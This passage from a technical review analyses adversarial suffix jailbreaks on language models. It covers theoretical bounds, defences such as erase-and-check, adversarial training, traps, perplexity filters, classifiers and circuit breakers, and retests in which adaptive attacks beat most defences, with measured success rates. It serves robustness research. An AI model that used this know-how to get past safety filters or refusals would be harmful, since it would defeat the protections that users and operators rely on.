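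- The model's weights are fixed, and only the prompt affects its behaviour.

A prompt $s$ changes the odds between the two components to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by at least about $e^{\beta}$. After enough sentences, the bad component dominates, however small $\alpha$ was. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

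$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough to bring the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$. If $\alpha$ is $e^{-20}$, or about one in 500 million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that is about five sentences (own calculation). Under the same assumptions, generating several replies and showing only the best-behaved one does not prevent the attack. With 1,000 replies, the bound rises by only 1.4 sentences (own calculation).

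The researchers tested the mechanism on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to show an undesired behaviour, such as disagreeableness, and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original shifted toward that behaviour after about three sentences. The experiment shows that such a shift can happen quickly, but not that the model is a mixture of this kind.

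The mixture assumption requires $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$ for texts of every length, with a single $\alpha$ above zero. This is a stronger condition than giving every reply a probability above zero, which the softmax already does. Suppose a model gives each further bad sentence only half the probability that the bad component does. After $n$ sentences, the ratio of the two probabilities is $2^{-n}$, so no fixed $\alpha$ works for every length. If the model's context holds at most $N$ sentences, $\alpha$ can be about $2^{-N}$, but then $\beta$ is about $\ln 2$ and the theorem's prompt is longer than $N$ sentences (own derivation). The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a model that keeps returning to refusal after harmful text, which is the behavior Qi and colleagues tried to train.

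Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The score rates only the next sentence, so a bad opening counts even if the rest of the reply is harmless or useless. The bad component is also inaccessible in practice, although a specially trained copy can stand in for it. The theorem assumes that only the prompt changes the model's behaviour, so it excludes systems that adjust the model's internal activations while it runs, which they recommend investigating. It also wouldn't cover an independent filter on the replies.

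Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that a token search would succeed. The prompt in its proof consists of whole sentences typical of the bad behaviour, sampled from the bad component, rather than a short string of arbitrary tokens. The mechanism does suggest that search would be easy for an attacker who can compare the two components, because each well-chosen sentence raises the odds of the bad component and the attacker can find the sentences one at a time. If the attacker can see only the target loss, that loss may fall with each sentence, or it may hardly change until the bad component has most of the weight.

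## What defences change and how they hold up

To stop a token search, a defence can change the loss landscape by removing successful suffixes, restricting which suffixes an attacker can send, or weakening the relation between the losses of neighbouring suffixes. It can also leave the landscape unchanged and hide the score or limit the number of tries. Any of these can lower GCG's success rate, but they differ in how well they hold up against a better search.

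### Removing solutions within a bound

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that provably blocks every suffix up to a chosen length of $d$ tokens, for any request that a safety filter recognizes as harmful. The procedure deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

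Suppose a system should refuse "Write a limerick about a lighthouse", each word is one token, and the filter flags this request. An attacker adds the tokens "zebra comma seven", and the filter no longer flags the result. With $d = 3$, the procedure checks four texts:

1. Write a limerick about a lighthouse zebra comma seven
2. Write a limerick about a lighthouse zebra comma
3. Write a limerick about a lighthouse zebra
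4. Write a limerick about a lighthouse

The fourth text is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whatever the three added tokens are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, four checks protect against all of the roughly 33 trillion possible three-token suffixes (own calculation). The guarantee does not cover four-token suffixes, because every text checked would then contain at least one token of the suffix.

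Write $h(P) = 1$ if the filter flags a request $P$, and $e(P) = 1$ if erase-and-check rejects it. Averaged over any set of harmful requests,

$$\mathbb{E}[e(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}[h(P)] \quad \text{for every suffix } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

The right-hand side involves no attack, so Kumar and colleagues could certify the procedure just by running the filter on ordinary harmful requests. Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose flagged 100%. The second figure comes from 120 requests, so the true rate could be as low as about 97.5% (own calculation). Without erase-and-check, a version of GCG aimed at the small classifier cut its detection rate to zero with 12 tokens.

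The main drawback of erase-and-check is that it can reject a harmless prompt that begins like a harmful one. It correctly accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts written by ChatGPT when it used Llama 2, and at least 98% with the small classifier, but real users' prompts are probably more varied.

The guarantee also takes much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt. For a 40-token prompt, checking every way of deleting up to six tokens takes about 4.6 million filter runs, and up to 20 tokens would take about 600 billion (own calculations). Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes only 21 runs. Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It caught over 90% of GCG's prompts but has no guarantee.

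No search can refute the theorem, so a retest would have to try longer suffixes, other forms of attack and harmful requests that the filter misses even with no suffix added, none of which the theorem covers.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training searches for attacks and teaches the model to refuse them. If the model also learns to refuse attacks the search did not find, the density of successful suffixes falls.

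The best-known early example for language models is R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. Finding one GCG suffix took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 kept a pool of 180 suffixes and improved a few of them at each training step. Running GCG from scratch each time would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with the 128 that the whole training took (own calculation). One part of the training loss pushed the model away from the target phrase $t$, and another pushed it toward a fixed refusal:

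$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The first part acts strongly only while the attack is working. Its value is 2.3 when the target phrase has a probability of 0.9, but 0.01 when the probability is 0.01 (own calculation). A third part, on ordinary conversations, helped keep the model useful.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B and 30.2% for Llama-2-13B. It could not reach a low loss on the trained model, so the training had changed the loss landscape that GCG searches and not just the model's replies. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training. Robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues later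 succeeded against this model on all 50 of their test requests, as judged by GPT-4. The training therefore left successful prompts in place, though it may have made GCG-like suffixes rarer, or only harder to reach.

Continuous adversarial training, a newer method, avoids the slow search over tokens. It adds a small vector to each token's embedding, chosen by gradient descent to make a harmful reply as likely as possible, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The resulting embeddings need not match any real token, so it is not obvious why this should protect against real suffixes. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on this model's error under a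 suffix attack, and the bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

The bound also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, so Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the stretching. In tests on six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance of robustness and usefulness than with the original method. The proof does not cover these models, and neither the proof nor the tests show whether successful suffixes became rarer.

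Finding the perturbations takes most of the computation in adversarial training, even without a token search. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes two thirds in a related method that perturbs activations inside the model. They found the perturbations on a pruned copy of the model and trained only a small added component, which cut the computation per step by 29.6% but reduced robustness moderately. Their work covers classifiers, not refusals. They also prove that correcting only the last token's activations is generally not enough, because attention carries information from the other suffix tokens into the final position.

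*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) argues from experience with image models that training on a fixed collection of attacks quickly fails against new ones. It adds that only training that keeps searching for attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. R2D2 and continuous training both search this way, so only the limit on kinds of attack applies to them.

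### Adding traps

One recent defence tries to create the local minima that the fourth premise of the landscape account says are rare. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune a model so that certain secret tokens lower the target loss without leading to compliance. (The method also goes by the name Snare.) They draw random suffixes and make a copy of each with some trap tokens swapped in. If $\ell$ is the loss of the original suffix and $\ell'$ that of the copy, training minimizes

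$$\max(0,\; \ell' - \ell + \gamma) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell'.$$

The first term makes the trap more attractive than the original suffix by a margin $\gamma$. The second keeps the trap's loss high enough to prevent a harmful reply.

With equal weights, these two terms add up to $\gamma + \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell$ whenever the first is above zero, so training raises the loss of the original suffix. Once the first term reaches zero, training raises the loss of the trap (own derivation). Both losses therefore rise, so the defence may succeed partly because the search has to reduce the loss further, and not only because of the traps. The training also compares random pairs of suffixes, which does not establish that a trap has no neighbour with a lower loss.

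Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% for TrapSuffix, with no slowdown and little loss of usefulness. Successful suffixes should contain recognizable signs of the trap tokens, and the researchers could trace 87.9% of attacks this way. In their tests, the defence held even when the attacker knew the traps. However, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues note in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) that an earlier defence for image classifiers, which also planted misleading solutions as honeypots, was unsuccessful. TrapSuffix's results therefore need to be retested independently.

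### Restricting the suffixes an attacker can send

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can reject text that a language model finds very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

A perplexity limit caps the number of suffixes that can pass. A suffix of $L$ tokens with a perplexity of at most $B$ has a probability of at least $B^{-L}$. The probabilities of all suffixes of that length add up to one, so at most $B^L$ of them can pass. With 20 tokens and a limit of 1,000, at most about 2^199 of the 2^299 possible suffixes pass (own derivation). The filter removes nearly all suffixes, but those that remain are still far too many to enumerate, and the cap does not determine how many of them are successful.

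In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than every request in AdvBench. On five models from 2023, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed. When the search had to lower perplexity as well as the target loss, its success rate soon fell below that of requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the search methods of the time and leave open whether better ones would change the result. Kumar and colleagues note that later attacks can get past perplexity filters.

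The filter wrongly flagged about 6% of normal instructions when it scored the whole prompt, and about 9% when it scored short stretches of text. Jain and colleagues call the loss of one prompt in ten untenable and suggest checking suspicious prompts further instead of rejecting them.

A cruder filter, called an n-gram limit with $n = 2$, could allow only pairs of adjacent tokens that occur in ordinary text. Suppose every token has 1,000 permitted successors in a vocabulary of 32,000. There are again about 2^199 permitted 20-token suffixes, but each has about 1,600 neighbours instead of 639,980 if the permitted pairs are random. This is because a replacement in the middle has to fit the tokens on both sides, which leaves about 31 choices per position.

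This would weaken the second premise. In the NK landscape with a correlation of 0.5, a very good candidate had about 1,200 better neighbours, and this filter would leave it with about three. However, a search could then test the whole neighbourhood in about three GCG steps. The filter would also reject about 86% of ordinary 200-token prompts if 1% of the pairs in such prompts were missing from the permitted list (own calculations).

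### Separate classifiers

With a classifier in front of the model, a suffix must get the request past the classifier and also make the model comply. If one suffix in 2^20 does the first, one in 2^60 does the second, and the two are independent, one in 2^80 does both. That would still leave about 2^219 successful 20-token suffixes (own calculation). The search becomes harder, but an attacker who can see the classifier's score can add it to the target loss. A classifier that reads the reply can also reject harmful content that comes after the target phrase.

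Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers that check for malicious instructions. Their attacks, which had access to the classifiers' scores, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks. The classifiers also flagged more harmless inputs than the other defences did. Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, partly because they are easy to add to an existing system.

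### Training the model's internal representations

Some defences target the activations that produce harmful text rather than the first words of the reply. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train a model so that its activations during a harmful answer point away from those of the original model. The answer then tends to break down into nonsense. This could eliminate suffixes that would otherwise work, even those that make the model begin by complying, a case where ordinary refusal training is weak. It could also leave working suffixes in place but make the gradient a poor guide to them, since the gradient passes through the same disrupted activations.

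When Nasr and colleagues retested circuit breakers, attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, so every request still had a prompt that worked. The result does not show how common working short token suffixes are on the defended model, because the successful attack did not search over them. If refusal depends on a few directions inside the model, moving or strengthening those directions might change how common such suffixes are, but only measuring this on the defended model could show by how much.

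### Hiding the score and limiting the tries

A service that returns only text hides the target loss, so the attacker can no longer see partial progress. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model processes for someone else. An attacker who sees only the replies gets what looks like an ordinary answer, with no direct sign of whether the injected instructions survived. The test attacker had a way to interpret the replies, and the paper argues that a real attacker without one could do no better. But a real attacker might build one, and the test allowed only ten tries on each of 30 scenarios. Hiding the loss also protects less against jailbreaks, because the attacker can read the reply and see whether it contains the limerick.

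Randomizing part of the computation adds noise to the measured losses. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a search needs about eight evaluations of each of two suffixes to detect a difference of 0.1 in their average losses at two standard errors. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 800 evaluations of each (own calculations). The noise therefore slows the search most when only small improvements are left, which may be after the attack has already succeeded. Randomization also makes replies less consistent for other users.

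Query limits restrict how many prompts an attacker can test in a given time. At 1,000 queries a day, the 256,000 evaluations of a 500-step GCG run would take 256 days, but with 100 accounts they would take less than three (own calculation). Lower limits slow the attack further but also get in the way of ordinary users. Even with only 100 tries per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet using blind sampling.

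Hiding scores, adding noise and limiting queries don't remove the suffixes that work. Hiding scores and limiting queries also don't stop an attacker from searching on a similar open model and trying the results on the target. These defences can still be worthwhile. Jain and colleagues propose measuring attackers by their computing budget, and note that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

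### Obfuscated gradients

Defences most often seem more robust than they are because the gradient no longer leads the search toward adversarial inputs that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem in defences for image classifiers and described three forms of it. The gradient can be missing or wrong because part of the computation is not smooth, vary at random because the defence uses randomness, or vanish or explode because the computation is very long.

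An example with one variable shows the first form. Suppose the loss is $(e-3)^2$, which has its minimum at $e = 3$. If a defence rounds $e$ to the nearest tenth before computing the loss, the slope is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent from $e = 0$ never moves. The minimum is still at 3, so a search that tries different values of $e$ can still find it (own example).

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and one adversarially trained classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack.

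They list five warning signs:

- single-step attacks do better than repeated ones
- attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them
- attacks with no limit on the changes still fail
- random sampling finds solutions that the gradient missed
- allowing larger changes does not increase success

Any of these suggests that the attack is failing because the defence obscures the gradients rather than because the model is robust, but their absence doesn't rule this out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise.

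Researchers responded by designing attacks for each new defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 more defences, although most of the designers had tried such attacks themselves.

Misleading gradients spoil GCG's shortlists of token swaps but don't change any suffix's score, so a search that chooses candidates another way could still find the same solutions. A defence also has to hold up against searches that make different kinds of edits. It might turn many suffixes into local minima for single-token swaps, yet leave easy routes for a search that inserts tokens or rewrites phrases. An attacker can also avoid searching on the defended model by finding a suffix on an undefended one. If that suffix transfers, the difficulty of searching on the defended model offers no protection.

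### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues applied these lessons to language models in October 2025. They retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, using gradients, reinforcement learning, searches in which a language model proposes changes, and more than 500 human participants. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the papers introducing the majority of them had reported rates near zero. The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack on each defence.

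| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | adds markers or repeats the user's instructions | over 95% each |
| RPO | adds an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | changes internal representations | 100% |
| StruQ | trains on examples of attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | classify text as safe or unsafe | over 90% each |
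| PIGuard | classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | runs a hidden test on the input | every case tested |
| MELON | compares two runs of the model | 95% |

These are large increases over fixed attacks, which had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates are not comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly protect refusals, while most of the others guard against prompt injection. On a selection of cases, the human attackers together succeeded in every case and one automated search succeeded in 69%, but this compares many people with a single method.

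Their view of gradient-based token search matters as much to the landscape account as these rates. They call such attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching in ordinary text instead, because the space of prompts is vast and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. The second reason amounts to claiming that the landscape is rugged, but they did not measure a correlation length. However, their own gradient-based attack reached 96% against RPO, so the method can work well on some defences.

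If the search is unreliable, a defence can look strong only because GCG fails against it. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that automated redesign of search algorithms raised the success rate against an adversarially hardened model from 82% to 100%. Solutions therefore existed in the 18% of cases where the best earlier method had failed to find them.

### Measurements that would show a changed landscape

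A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a defence changed the loss landscape or only defeated the search algorithm used in the test. Researchers could find out by taking six measurements on the same model before and after adding the defence.

**Recovery of planted solutions** tests whether the search can find a solution that is known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues built such a test for image classifiers by replacing the defended network's last layer with one that gives a different answer for at least one image within the attacker's reach. A sound attack should nearly always find such an image, but the original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. In one case, the attack found the planted solution only 4% of the time. Once the researchers corrected this attack, it found every planted solution and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from about 60% to at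 most 1%.

Carlini and colleagues used the same idea in their brute-force test on an undefended GPT-2. On a defended language model, researchers could choose a harmless phrase that the model readily repeats when asked, then check whether the search finds any input that produces it. A search that fails this test is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Passing would not prove that the search is strong enough, because natural solutions may be harder to find than the planted one. Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

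**The blind success rate**, the share of random suffixes that work, estimates solution density. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred inputs. If 300,000 random suffixes all fail on a request, its solution density is probably below one in 100,000 (own calculation). A fall to that level from one in 100 would mean the defence had removed most solutions. But sampling cannot measure much lower densities, and a guided search may still find the remaining solutions easily. If random suffixes succeed where the guided search fails, the guided search is not working properly.

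Correlation length shows whether neighbouring suffixes still have related losses after a defence is applied. The best comparison would score the same walks on the defended and undefended models, including walks that favour lower losses. A much shorter correlation length on the defended model would be evidence that the defence had made the landscape more rugged for that type of change. A defence could still work without changing the correlation length, for example by raising every loss by the same amount. The measurement also does not show whether any successful suffixes exist, and researchers would have to repeat it for each type of change.

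Plotting **success against budget** shows whether an attack failed because it stopped too soon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not rise. If the curve is still rising, the reported success rate is too low. A flat curve may mean that no solutions are left, that every run gets stuck in the same local optima, or that the loss no longer tracks success. Comparing the loss with the success rate helps narrow down the cause. On R2D2 the loss stayed high, while for an attack with a badly chosen target the loss can fall without raising the success rate.

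**The gain from restarts** helps distinguish bad luck from a problem that affects every run. If new runs often succeed on requests where earlier ones failed, working suffixes still exist and the defence has only made the search less likely to find them. If new runs never succeed, there may be no working suffixes left, or every run may be getting stuck in the same way or starting in an equally bad region. Ten restarts are not many, since if each has a 10% chance of success, all ten will still fail 35% of the time (own calculation).

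A transfer test checks whether suffixes that worked before the defence still work. Researchers can optimize suffixes on the undefended version of the model and try them on the defended one, sending the same requests without a suffix as a baseline. If these suffixes do better than those found by searching on the defended model, the defence has made working suffixes harder to find but has not removed them. If none of them work, the defence has removed those solutions, but it may have left others or created new ones.

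These measurements are more informative together than separately. If a search still recovers planted solutions on the defended model, but blind success, transfer and the gain from restarts all fall sharply, the defence has most likely reduced the number of solutions. If the search misses planted solutions but old suffixes still transfer, the defence has made solutions harder to find without removing them. Nobody appears to have published all six measurements for any defended language model.
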